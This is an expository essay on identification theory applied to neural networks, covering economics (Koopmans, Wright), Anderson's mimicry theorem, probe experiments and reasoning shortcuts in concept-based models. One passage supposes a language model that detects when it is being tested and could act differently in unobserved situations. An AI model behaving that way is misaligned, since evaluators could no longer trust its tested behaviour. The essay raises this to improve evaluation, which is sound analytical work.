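# When a model's behaviour identifies its internal concepts and decision rules

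## What it means for concepts and decision rules to be identified

Identification theory is the part of econometrics that studies what unlimited data could establish about the process that produced them. Economists developed it in the first half of the twentieth century, largely to find out whether they could infer from market records how buyers and sellers behave. The same problem arises with artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Anyone with access to a network can observe its behaviour, but claims about what it represents, believes or aims at go beyond its behaviour to the steps between input and output.

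We can write a network's behaviour as g(f(x)), where x is an input. The *concept map* f turns the input into the concepts the network works with, and the *decision rule* g turns those concepts into an output. A *structure* is a particular pair of f and g. Someone who observes only the network's behaviour sees x and g(f(x)), and has to infer f(x).

The meaning of f and g depends on the system. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose architecture separates a concept extractor (f), which maps an input to high-level concepts, from an inference layer (g), which turns the concepts into a prediction. If the task is to tell whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum, f should identify the digits and g should work out whether their sum is odd. A network can produce correct labels even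 when both f and g are wrong, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) illustrates.

For a language model that chooses actions, f(x) is a belief, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, and g combines the belief with preferences about outcomes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask patients follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may want to avoid burdening the patient. Suppose the agent asks another question only when its estimate of the chance that its diagnosis is wrong exceeds some threshold. It asks nothing if its estimate is 5% and its threshold is 10%, or if its estimate is 30% and its threshold is 40%. The transcripts look the same in both cases, but an overconfident agent needs more accurate probabilities, while a reluctant one needs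 to weigh the burden of a question differently.

For an agent that pursues goals, f can stand for its reward (the value it places on possible outcomes) and g for the planning that turns that reward into actions. An agent that keeps losing at chess may want to win but plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more generally that nobody can infer an agent's reward from its behaviour without assumptions about its planning.

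Some differences between structures don't matter. A network might store "odd" as 1 and "even" as 0, or the other way round, with a decision rule to match. This is a *relabelling*, and no sensible claim depends on which labels the network uses. Doubling every reward also doesn't matter, since it leaves the agent's preferences in the same order. The difference between the medical agents does matter, because believing the chance of error is 5% is different from believing it is 30%.

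### Why market data fix neither curve

The textbook case of the problem is a market. An economist wants to know how much more people would buy at a lower price (the demand curve) and how much more producers would sell at a higher one (the supply curve). The available data are a list of prices and quantities traded. Take a made-up market:

demand: q = 10 − p + u

supply: q = 2 + p + v

Here p is the price, q is the quantity, and u and v are unobserved daily shifts in the two curves, each averaging zero. Trade takes place where the curves cross, so the daily records form a cloud of points around a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. Each point lies on both of that day's curves, and a line fitted to the cloud need not have the same slope as either curve.

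Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and passes off the result as demand. Two-fifths of demand plus three-fifths of supply then serves as a fake supply equation. In the made-up market this gives:

forged demand: q = 7⅓ − ⅓p + u′

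forged supply: q = 5⅕ + ⅕p + v′

where u′ and v′ are the corresponding mixtures of u and v. Any price and quantity that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the forged ones. The forged curves even slope the right way. Unless the economist knows something about how u and v are related, no number of further trading days will expose the fraud. The two pairs of curves are *observationally equivalent*: they imply exactly the same data.

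Both pairs describe the market equally well, and Koopmans's answer was that the choice between them does not matter so long as nothing changes, because forecasting tomorrow from yesterday requires only the pattern in the data. But if the government starts charging sellers a tax of 2 per unit, average sales fall from 6 to 5 with the true curves and only to 5.75 with the forged ones. Structures that fit every past observation equally well can predict different effects of a policy, and those effects are usually what people want to know. The developer of the medical agent is in the same position when choosing a remedy.

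### How weather traces out demand

Philip Wright, an American economist, published a solution in an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) credits the appendix with introducing the method. The idea is to find something that moves one curve and leaves the other alone, and for farm products the weather is a natural candidate. Let r be rainfall, measured as a departure from its average, and let it raise supply:

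demand: q = 10 − p + u

supply: q = 2 + p + r + v

A mixture of the supply and demand equations can no longer be mistaken for the demand curve, because any mixture that includes the supply equation also includes rain, r, which does not appear in demand. The economist can now find the slope of demand by comparing wet seasons with dry ones. Setting the two curves equal gives an average price of 4 − r/2 and an average quantity of 6 + r/2, so an extra unit of rain lowers the average price by half a unit and raises the average quantity by half a unit. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1, the true slope of demand.

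The assumption that rain does not enter the demand equation is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that a variable affects one part of the structure and not the other. Rain is the *instrument*, a variable that changes independently and affects the outcome only through the part of the structure under study. Because rain changes the quantity people buy only by changing the price, we can use it to learn how buyers respond to price.

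An instrument must also affect the curve it is meant to shift. Koopmans pointed out that if rain had no effect on supply, the demand curve would again be unidentified. Data can settle this by showing whether prices move with rainfall. The exclusion restriction is harder to check and usually rests on knowledge of the market. Wright had seen how it can fail. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore published a statistical "law of demand" for pig iron in which the price rose as the quantity rose. Wright replied in a review that rain may shift the supply of crops, but it shifts the *demand* for pig iron through its effect on general business conditions. Moore's line was probably closer to a supply curve. Wright remarked that manufacturers who relied on it and quadrupled their output in the hope of a higher price would be disappointed.

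### Partial answers

Rain does not identify the supply curve. The supply equation already contains r, so adding a multiple of the demand equation to it gives another equation of the permitted form. The data still limit the possible supply curves. An extra unit of rain raised sales by half a unit even though the price fell, and a falling price by itself makes producers sell less. At a given price, then, an extra unit of rain must raise supply by more than half a unit, and any amount above that fits the data.

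That range is the *identified set*: all the values a quantity can take among the admissible structures that fit the data. For a network, let b(x) be the behaviour observed on input x, and let Q be the quantity in dispute, for instance the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. The identified set is

{ Q(f, g) : (f, g) is admissible, and g(f(x)) = b(x) for every x in the support }

where the *support* is the range of inputs on which anyone has observed the network. If the set contains one value, Q is *identified*. If it contains several values but excludes others, Q is *partially identified*, and the analyst can report bounds. If it excludes nothing, the data have no bearing on the claim.

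This definition applies to one quantity at a time, which is useful because a whole structure is rarely identified. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on both this year's income and last year's. The data determine the relative importance of the two incomes but don't constrain the response to price at all. Similarly, an analyst may be able to establish how a language model ranks a set of patients by risk, but not the probability it assigns to any of them.

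### More data of the same kind

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys more than two dozen uses of the word "identification" in econometrics and reduces them to one procedure. The researcher starts with what unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, then checks whether that knowledge, together with the assumptions, leaves only one possible value for the quantity of interest. This procedure comes before estimation, which uses a finite sample to approximate the value and cannot succeed if unlimited data would leave several values possible.

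Manski (2022) observes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more observations reduce statistical problems, but only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can resolve identification problems.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know why a language model refuses harmful requests. The model may be responding to the harm, or to the blunt wording of harmful requests in the standard test. If it refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, the standard error on the refusal rate is 3 percentage points. With 10,000 requests and the same refusal rate, it is 0.3 points. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help the evaluator choose between the two explanations, because both imply the same rate on bluntly worded requests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion about safety evaluations that stay within one testing regime.

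Politely worded harmful requests would help, and a few might be enough, because they would extend the tested inputs to cases where the two explanations predict different answers. Whether new tests are of "the same kind" therefore depends on the rival explanations. Even a thousand new prompts are the same kind of test if all the remaining explanations predict the same answers to them.

### From chosen outputs to interventions

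Analysts can also change what they record. The main kinds of evidence about a network, from weakest to strongest, are as follows.

| Evidence | What the analyst records | Two structures remain equivalent if |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen outputs | The output the network gives for each input | they choose the same outputs |
| Output probabilities | The probability of every possible output | they also give each output the same probability |
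| Activations | The numbers the network computes internally while processing the input | they also imply the same activations |
| Interventions on activations | The output after the analyst has overwritten some of those numbers | they also imply the same response to each overwriting |

If the analyst keeps the earlier records and the same assumptions, each step down the table either shrinks the identified set or leaves it unchanged, because any structure that fits the fuller record also fits the earlier one.

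When a network picks its outputs at random according to its output probabilities, an analyst can recover those probabilities by asking the same question many times. Direct access to them then makes estimation easier, mostly by reducing the number of samples needed, which is the benefit that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes. When a network always gives its most probable output, it repeats the same answer whether its probability of refusing is 51% or 99%. In this case, direct access can let the analyst distinguish structures that produce identical outputs.

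A pair of functions f and g implies nothing about a network's activations without an assumption about how the network encodes its concepts. Neuroeconomists face the same problem when they use brain measurements to choose between theories of choice. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), neural measurements can distinguish two structures that agree on choices if and only if the structures imply different distributions of the encoded variables, given those choices.

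Interventions are useful because activations alone show only correlations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations and measuring the refusal rate can distinguish these cases. A successful intervention shows that changing this layer changes refusals under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show whether other parts of the network can produce refusals as well.

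*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often have access only to a model's outputs, at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals is highly limited. These third parties therefore usually need to know what the top row of the table can establish, perhaps with some help from the second.

### Identified relative to what

Whether a quantity is identified depends on the kind of evidence available and the set of structures considered admissible. For example, rainfall data alone do not determine the slope of the supply curve. The same data do determine it if the economist also assumes that the unobserved shifts in supply and demand are independent. Any false supply curve that fits the data would include some of the shifts in demand, so its own shifts would be correlated with them, which the assumption rules out.

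Work on language models depends just as heavily on such assumptions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's answers to many prompts as the product of one hidden number, its degree of belief, and a decision rule for each prompt. They note that if the rules are flexible enough, a single real number can encode any behaviour, since its decimal digits could list the answers. The claim that the model "acts on a belief" would then be compatible with any behaviour. It gains content when they restrict the rules, for example by requiring that the probability of an action rise or fall steadily with the belief.

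Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, thought that scientific honesty forbids adding restrictions merely to leave a single structure. Restrictions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from considerations of simplicity. At the very least, readers need to see what the restrictions are. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on the internal workings of networks and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. They also found none in a larger audit of thirty papers, but this is weaker evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would seldom show up. The ten papers were deliberately selected, so they can't be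 used to estimate how common the omission is.

### The analyst's questions

Someone making or judging a claim about a network's concepts can ask the questions in a fixed order. The silent medical agent illustrates this order.

1. What is the claim? Suppose it is that the agent asks no questions because it underestimates its own chance of error, which is in fact 30%. The disputed quantity is the agent's estimate of that chance.
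2. What has anyone observed? So far, only transcripts in which the agent gives a diagnosis without asking anything.
3. Which rivals fit? An agent with an accurate estimate of 30% and a strong reluctance to bother patients would produce the same transcripts.
4. What would rule them out? The analyst can tell the agent to ask whenever its chance of error exceeds a stated threshold, and then lower the threshold step by step. The threshold is an instrument if it changes the agent's decision rule and leaves its estimate alone.
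5. What remains? Say the agent starts asking once the threshold drops below 25%. If it follows the instruction exactly, its estimate is 25%. If it adds some reluctance of its own to the stated threshold, its estimate is higher than that. Either way the estimate is at least 25%, so severe overconfidence is out. Had the agent started asking only below 5%, the same reasoning would give an estimate of at least 5%, and both explanations would still stand.

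## Building a rival that behaves identically

Before running any experiment, an analyst can test a claim about a model's concepts on paper by looking for a rival, meaning another structure that behaves identically but for which the claim is false. If an admissible rival exists, behaviour alone cannot establish the claim. Failing to find one is less conclusive, because the analyst may not have looked hard enough.

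One recipe produces rivals for almost any model. Let T be an *invertible recoding*, a rule that turns each set of concept values into another, and let T⁻¹ be the rule that exactly undoes it. Apply T after the concept map and T⁻¹ before the decision rule:

new concept map: f\*(x) = T(f(x))

new decision rule: g\*(z) = g(T⁻¹(z))

The new structure's behaviour is g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))), which equals g(f(x)) because T⁻¹ undoes T. This holds for every input, so further testing cannot distinguish the two structures.

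The two silent medical agents from the previous section fit this recipe. Here T doubles each estimate of the chance of error and adds 20 percentage points, and the result is still a valid probability for any estimate up to 40%. The overconfident agent's estimate rises from 5% to 30% and its threshold from 10% to 40%, which turns it into the reluctant agent. This T keeps the estimates in order, so the rival undermines claims about how large an estimate is, but not claims about which patients the agent is surest of. A recoding that shuffled the estimates below the threshold among themselves would undermine both kinds of claim.

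### Two models of XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") compares two bits, a and b, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Model A stores a and b, and its decision rule outputs 1 when they differ. Model B stores a and s, where s = a XOR b, and its decision rule outputs s. The recoding T(a, b) = (a, a XOR b) converts A's stored values into B's.

| Input (a, b) | A stores (a, b) | B stores (a, s) | Output of both | A's output after flipping the stored a | B's output after flipping the stored a |
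|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The models agree on all four possible inputs. But the claim "the decision rule compares a with b" is true of A and false of B, where the concept map has already made the comparison. Flipping the stored a while holding the other stored value fixed distinguishes the models, because it always changes A's output and never changes B's. This test works only if the analyst knows which values the model stores separately. Flipping a in B while holding s, the result of the comparison, fixed corresponds to flipping both a and b in A, which also leaves A's output unchanged.

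The four states A stores can swap places in 24 ways, so A has 24 invertible recodings. Many of these differ only in the order of the two bits or in swapping a bit's 0 and 1. Grouping those together leaves three structures, which store a and b, a and s, or b and s.

Other rivals store less information. Model C stores only s. It gives the right output on every input, but no invertible recoding leads from A to C, because a cannot be recovered from s alone. A decision rule can produce the right outputs from a concept map if and only if the map never merges two inputs that receive different outputs. The behaviour of any XOR model therefore establishes that its concept map separates pairs of matching bits from pairs of differing bits, but not whether the model stores a.

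### Which rivals matter

Rivals come in three kinds, and they threaten different claims.

| Rival | XOR example | Claims it can undermine | What can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A model like A that stores b with 0 and 1 swapped | None of substance | Nothing needs to |
| Rival that differs only inside | Model B or C | What the model stores, believes or aims at; what happens if someone alters one part of it | Internal evidence or further assumptions |
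| Rival that also behaves differently outside the support | A model that outputs 1 if either bit is 1, when nobody has tested a = b = 1 | All of these, and predictions about new inputs | Tests on the right new inputs |

Suppose a language model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, and an evaluator concludes that it does not detect tests. A rival model that detects tests but ignores that information on every input would behave identically, so the conclusion could be false. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can ignore this possibility, but retraining might change the decision rule to use that information, so a developer who plans to retrain the model has to consider it. Both need to consider a rival that detects tests and acts on that information in some situation nobody has observed.

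*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Much earlier research studied training procedures that can return several models that perform about equally well on familiar data but diverge after deployment. Sevetlidis asks what remains unknown about a model's internal representation even when its predictions are completely fixed. Either problem can arise from a joint reasoning shortcut, which is a concept map and rule that together fit every training label but differ in substance from the intended pair.

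Whether a recoding counts as a relabelling depends on the claim about the model's concepts. Doubling the medical agent's stored number and adding 20 makes no difference if the number is only an arbitrary code for its belief, but it changes the belief if the number is the probability the agent assigns to being wrong. The analyst has to settle what the concepts mean before dismissing a rival as a relabelling.

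### Anderson's mimicry theorem

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, in a long argument about what the mind stores when a person pictures an object. Some thought it stored something like a picture, with the object's spatial layout intact. Others thought it stored *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, in the same format it uses for verbal information.

Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural experiments could not settle the matter, because they test a representation only together with the processes that use it. Anderson credits this idea to Zenon Pylyshyn, a prominent critic of the picture theory who later criticised Anderson too. Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* illustrates the idea with geometry. To find out whether two lines cross, someone can prove a theorem,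 solve a pair of equations for the lines' coordinates, or draw the lines and look. Each representation needs a different process, but all give the same answer.

Anderson divides a model of the mind into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, K, turns one representation into another, perhaps many times. Decoding, D, turns the final representation into a response. E corresponds to the concept map, and K and D together correspond to the decision rule.

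A rival representation must meet a condition that Anderson calls preservation of internal distinctions. There must be a one-to-one map T from the original representations to the rival ones, with an inverse that a computer could calculate, and T must match up the two encodings of every stimulus. The rival therefore cannot merge stimuli that the original keeps apart. Anderson then builds its processes as follows:

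E\*(S) = T(E(S))

K\*(z) = T(K(T⁻¹(z)))

D\*(z) = D(T⁻¹(z))

Suppose the original model is in state I and the rival is in the corresponding state T(I). The original moves to K(I), and the rival moves to T(K(T⁻¹(T(I)))) = T(K(I)), so their states still correspond. The same holds after any number of steps. If we again call the original's final state I, the rival's response is D\*(T(I)) = D(T⁻¹(T(I))) = D(I), which is the same as the original's.

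The rival goes through a matching step for each step of the original, so it can also reproduce reaction times if matching steps take equally long. This result is stronger than what the recoding recipe alone provides, because that recipe does not cover how long a model takes.

Requiring a computable inverse is a mild condition, and Anderson doubts that any process in the brain would violate it. Preserving every distinction is stricter. Model C fails this condition as a rival to A because it merges the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), yet it still mimics A perfectly at XOR. So the condition, though sufficient for mimicry, is not necessary on a single task. If the task also required the models to output a, C would fail but B would still succeed.

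### Turning a letter without a picture

Anderson applies the construction to an experiment by the psychologists Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer to answer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of 1s and 0s. The model turns the grid by a small angle at each time step until the letter is upright, then checks how closely the filled cells match those of a stored letter. The propositional model lists the letter's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's orientation. It changes the orientation by the same small angle at each time step, then compares the final list with a stored one. Both models therefore take longer when the tilt is larger.

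If the propositional model followed the theorem's recipe literally, it would convert its list into a grid, turn the grid and convert it back at every step. Anderson points out that it can instead change the angles in the list directly. Making the list change its angles slowly is no more contrived than making the grid turn slowly, since a computer could do either in one go. In both models the gradual turning is an assumption about the process, and the reaction times support that assumption rather than the use of a picture.

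Anderson thinks, in a footnote, that making claims only about processes probably doesn't help much with this problem. A process has to specify the form of its inputs and outputs, which constrains the representation somewhat. But two different processes can still mimic each other if the encoding and decoding around them change to compensate. Claims about a decision rule alone therefore need the same test as claims about a concept map.

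### Anderson's exceptions

Anderson allowed that evidence other than behaviour might narrow the choice. If scientists could watch the brain operate on pictures or propositions, that would seem to settle the question, but Anderson thought physiological data offered nothing like direct observation of either. For example, findings that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks fit the view that this half holds pictures, but also the view that it holds propositions about visual things, or merely the procedures for spatial tasks.

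Brain imaging has since provided far more data, but Hauk and Tschentscher concluded in *The Body of Evidence* (2013) that it had not yet separated representation from process. If the word "kick" activates brain areas that control movement, the activity may be part of understanding the word or a by-product of having understood it. An artificial network fits Anderson's exception better than a brain does because its developer can record every activation exactly, but the developer still has to show which concepts the activations encode.

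Anderson also considered parsimony and efficiency as possible constraints. Some experiments suggested that people match complex shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer to match verbal material as it becomes more complex. A theory with a single propositional format could reproduce this only by supposing that the mind deliberately processes words more slowly than it could. Anderson called that assumption "outrageously inefficient". He thought such evidence might eventually show whether the mind uses one format or two, but not what either format is like.

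### The objections

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and the inference that propositional theories deserve as much credence as picture theories because both can account for the same data. Hayes-Roth also maintained that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

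The objection about invertibility does limit the theorem. A coarse grid merges shapes that differ only slightly, while a list of exact lengths and angles keeps them apart, so the theorem does not guarantee that the grid can mimic the list. If people can tell such shapes apart, the coarse grid is wrong. But a defender of pictures can propose a finer grid, and the two theories may then be equivalent again. Success at a task therefore shows that the mind has kept a distinction, but not in what format.

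Failure is harder to interpret. If people confuse two shapes, they may represent both the same way, or they may represent them differently but not use the difference when deciding.

Anderson and Hayes-Roth disagreed less than their dispute suggests about how plausible such rivals are. The theorem shows that a rival exists, but not whether it is simpler or more complicated than the original. Anderson had not argued that all rivals are equally plausible, and he accepted that one which worked only through elaborate conversions would be worth rejecting for that reason.

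Pylyshyn wanted a theory to do more than reproduce behaviour. In *What has language to do with perception*, he held that a theory of mental processes must isolate mechanisms that stay fixed across all tasks. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main way to choose between computational theories. This is evidence, such as response times, about which tasks need more processing than others.

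For example, suppose each XOR model stores its input before it receives a question. If the question is "what was b?", A reads off the answer, while B has to work it out from a and s. If the question is "did the bits differ?", B reads off the answer and A has to work it out. If working out an answer takes longer than reading it off, A will be quicker on the first question and B on the second.

Anderson could make A and B behave identically again by supposing that B works out its answers as quickly as A reads them off. The 1978 report defends such speed-ups on the grounds that nobody knew enough about the brain to exclude them. Requiring a model to use the same mechanisms in every task isn't enough to exclude them either, because one recoding can apply to all of the model's processes at once. The requirement can exclude them when it also limits what a mechanism can do in a single step, or how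 long a step takes.

For an artificial network, the developer often knows such limits. Suppose the decision rule is a single unit that multiplies the two stored values by fixed weights m and n, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. For model A to have this rule, the input (0, 0) must give 0, so t cannot be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so m and n must each exceed t. But then m + n exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the input (1, 1) gives 1 when it should give 0. Model A is therefore inadmissible. Of the three structures that remained after setting aside relabellings, only the two that store s are left, so the analyst has learned something about the concept map by combining behaviour with a fact about the architecture.

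Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). The theorem holds under its stated conditions, and the warning that behaviour tests representations and processes together is also correct. The conclusion that behavioural data cannot decide between representations holds only if the processes are unrestricted. Pylyshyn was right that restricting the processes can decide the matter, but the restrictions need independent support, and psychologists at the time had little.

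Anderson thought experiments were useful despite this result. Most models make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every rival that behaves identically to it. Likewise, an evaluator who shows that a language model's answers are inconsistent with a particular pairing of belief and decision rule rules out every recoding of that pair.

### Representations and output heads

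Engineers often describe a trained classifier in similar terms. Its earlier layers compute a *representation* of the input, and an output *head* turns the representation into a prediction. These are the concept map and decision rule under other names. Researchers then describe the representation in terms such as "compressed" or "free of irrelevant information". Sevetlidis asks when a classifier's predictions can support such descriptions.

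The answer is the usual condition for being identified, applied to pairs of representation and head that give the same predictions. The paper's method of building rivals is more useful in practice. Take any representation f(x), append some further information q(x), and let the head ignore the addition:

new representation: f\*(x) = (f(x), q(x))

new head: g\*(u, v) = g(u)

The predictions stay exactly the same. Model B is a case of this, since it is model C with a appended and ignored.

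An invertible recoding undermines claims about how a model divides information into concepts. It does not undermine claims that the model has discarded some piece of information, because it never changes which inputs the concept map merges. Appending, which adds stored information that the model ignores, undermines claims that something is absent, such as "this model does not represent the patient's race" or "this representation is unaffected by rotating the image". No set of predictions can support such claims if the admissible structures include one with the ignored information added.

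Sevetlidis demonstrates this on standard image collections, using *probes*, small classifiers trained to recover a given piece of information from a representation. One collection, OfficeHome, contains pictures of objects in several visual styles. A probe identified the style from the original representation 66.7% of the time. After Sevetlidis appended a style label to the representation, the probe succeeded every time, and the classifier's predictions did not change. Both results follow from the construction, so they show that a probe's score can change while behaviour stays fixed, but not that ordinary training produces networks that contain large amounts of information they don't use.

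A second experiment is closer to ordinary training. Sevetlidis used five training methods, with ten runs of each, to train networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with either water or land in the background. The selected models averaged between 87.7% and 89.0% accuracy, but their internal representations differed a great deal. The *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a representation varies, averaged 35.7 under standard training and 1.9 under a method that forces the representation through a narrow layer. A probe recovered the background 88.7% of the time under standard training and 82.1% under the narrow-layer method.

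These networks are not exact rivals, because similar accuracy is a much weaker condition than identical behaviour. Their average accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5% to 63.1%, depending on the method. Networks whose representations held less information about the background did not reliably do better on that combination. The method with the best result had one of the two highest probe scores for background, although results varied considerably between runs. Finding information about the background in a representation is therefore poor evidence of how much the predictions depend on it.

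Restrictions on the head can make some of these claims testable. Suppose the head never gives the same output for two different representations. Then if rotating an image leaves the output unchanged, the representation must be unchanged too, and behaviour has identified a property of the concept map. This restriction is strong, because a head that outputs only "waterbird" or "landbird" can satisfy it only if the representation takes at most two values. A head that outputs precise probabilities can satisfy it when the representation takes many more values, so an analyst who can see the probabilities may be able to defend the restriction even though it would be absurd for labels alone.

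Sevetlidis also considers selection rules, which pick one structure from those that give the same predictions. The training procedure may act as such a rule, for instance by favouring representations that contain nothing unnecessary. An analyst who dismisses a rival on these grounds needs evidence that training has this tendency, which the classifier's predictions cannot provide.

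## When training labels fix both the concepts and the rule

Bortolotti and colleagues study classifiers with an explicit concept layer, which holds values such as "the first digit is 3". This layer separates the concept map from the decision rule, so they can work out exactly when a network that gets every training label right must have the intended concepts and the intended rule. They count the pairs of concept map and rule that fit the labels, leaving out those that differ from the intended pair only by a relabelling. If none remain and some further assumptions hold, the labels identify both the concepts and the rule.

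Earlier research considered a simpler case, in which the developer writes the rule and the network learns only the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Because the car must stop for either one, the network may label both as "red light" and the car will still stop whenever it should. This mistake becomes dangerous if the rule changes to let the car ignore red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are in the road. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then drive at them. The label "red light" would also mislead anyone who asked why the car had stopped.

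Such a concept map is a *reasoning shortcut*. It produces the right labels under a fixed rule, but its concepts do not mean what the developer intended. A network that also learns its rule can produce the right labels with the wrong concepts in more ways, because errors in the rule can cancel errors in the concepts.

### The intended pair

Write t for the true concepts in an input, such as the digits someone actually wrote, and f(t) for the concepts the network extracts from it. Let g₀ be the correct rule. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a network has the *intended semantics* if some recoding R satisfies

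f(t) = R(t)

g(c) = g₀(R⁻¹(c))

for all true concepts t and all extracted values c. R may do only two things: change the order of the concepts, and rename the values of each concept separately. The network may store the second digit first, or store every 3 as a 7, provided that its rule undoes the change.

A model has the intended semantics only if R does not mix concepts. In the XOR example, recoding (a, b) as (a, a XOR b) mixes the two bits, so if model A is the intended one, model B lacks the intended semantics.

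A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a set of concepts and a rule that together fit the training labels perfectly but lack the intended semantics. Suppose the training set for the odd-sum task contains only pairs of digits that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A network could extract 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtract the second number from the first. It would label every training pair correctly, since 0 − 0 and 1 − 1 are 0, and 1 − 0 is 1. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, it would return −1, which is not a possible label.

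The number of shortcuts is

Σ 1[ g(f(t)) = g₀(t) for every t in the training data ] − C

The sum runs over every possible pair (f, g), and the bracket is 1 if the pair fits and 0 otherwise. C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For k concepts with n₁, …, nₖ possible values, C is n₁! × … × nₖ! times the number of ways to reorder concepts that have the same number of values. For the two bits of XOR, C is 2! × 2! × 2! = 8, which is why A's 24 recodings form only 24 / 8 = 3 structures.

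### One digit, counted by hand

A network could be trained to label a single handwritten digit, always 0, 1 or 2, as odd or even. Its concept layer can hold one of three values, "zero", "one" or "two". The developer hopes each value will represent the digit it is named after, but nothing in the training ensures this.

A concept map assigns one of three values to each of three digits, so there are 3³ = 27 maps. A rule assigns one of two labels to each of the three values, so there are 2³ = 8 rules. This gives 27 × 8 = 216 pairs of a map and a rule.

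| What the concept map does | Maps | Rules that fit each map | Pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each digit its own value | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Gives 0 and 2 the same value, and 1 another | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Gives 1 the same value as 0, as 2 or as both | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Eighteen pairs fit the labels. The six in the top row are the intended pair under different names (C = 3! = 6), which leaves 12 shortcuts. All of them merge 0 with 2. Each merged map leaves one of the three values unused, so it fits the labels with two rules, one that maps the unused value to odd and one that maps it to even.

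If the developer fixes the rule so that "zero" and "two" mean even and "one" means odd, then the digit 1 must be labelled "one", while 0 and 2 can each be labelled "zero" or "two". This allows four concept maps, which are the intended one, one that swaps 0 and 2, and two that merge them. When the rule is fixed, Bortolotti and colleagues count every map except the intended one as a shortcut, so there are three. Their general definition would treat the swap as a relabelling, but it matters here because the developer has named the concepts and will interpret them by those names.

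Suppose the model also learns a second task with the same concepts, "is it 0?" The digit 0 gets the labels even and yes, 1 gets odd and no, and 2 gets even and no. No two digits share both labels, so the concept map cannot merge any of them. This leaves only the six maps in the top row, each with one rule per task, and no shortcut remains. Using "is it 1?" as the second task would not have ruled out any of the maps that merge digits, because it also gives 0 and 2 the same label.

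The count also depends on which concepts the analyst assumes. If the true concepts are "odd" and "even", there are 4 maps and 4 rules, and 2 of the 16 pairs fit the labels. Both are the same as the intended pair, up to renaming the concepts. The same odd-or-even labels are therefore enough to identify the network's concepts if it represents parity, but not if it represents the digit.

### From counting to identification

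The count covers only concept maps that give each input a definite value, but most networks assign probabilities, such as 70% "zero" and 30% "two". By the theorem, if three assumptions hold and there are no shortcuts among the definite pairs, then every network that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics, including networks that assign probabilities.

Bortolotti and colleagues assume extrapolability, meaning that the input always reveals the true concepts. This fails if, for example, a parked van hides a pedestrian. They also assume deterministic knowledge, meaning that the true concepts determine the label, which fails if human labellers disagree about identical scenes.

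The remaining assumption, extremality, restricts the rule. When the concept layer divides its probability between two values that lead to different labels, the rule must give its most likely label a lower probability than it would give the most likely label for at least one of those values alone. This excludes a rule that outputs "odd" with certainty when the concept layer is split 60–40 between "zero" and "two", and "even" with certainty when the split is 40–60. Such a rule could encode any label in the concept probabilities, whatever the concepts were supposed to mean.

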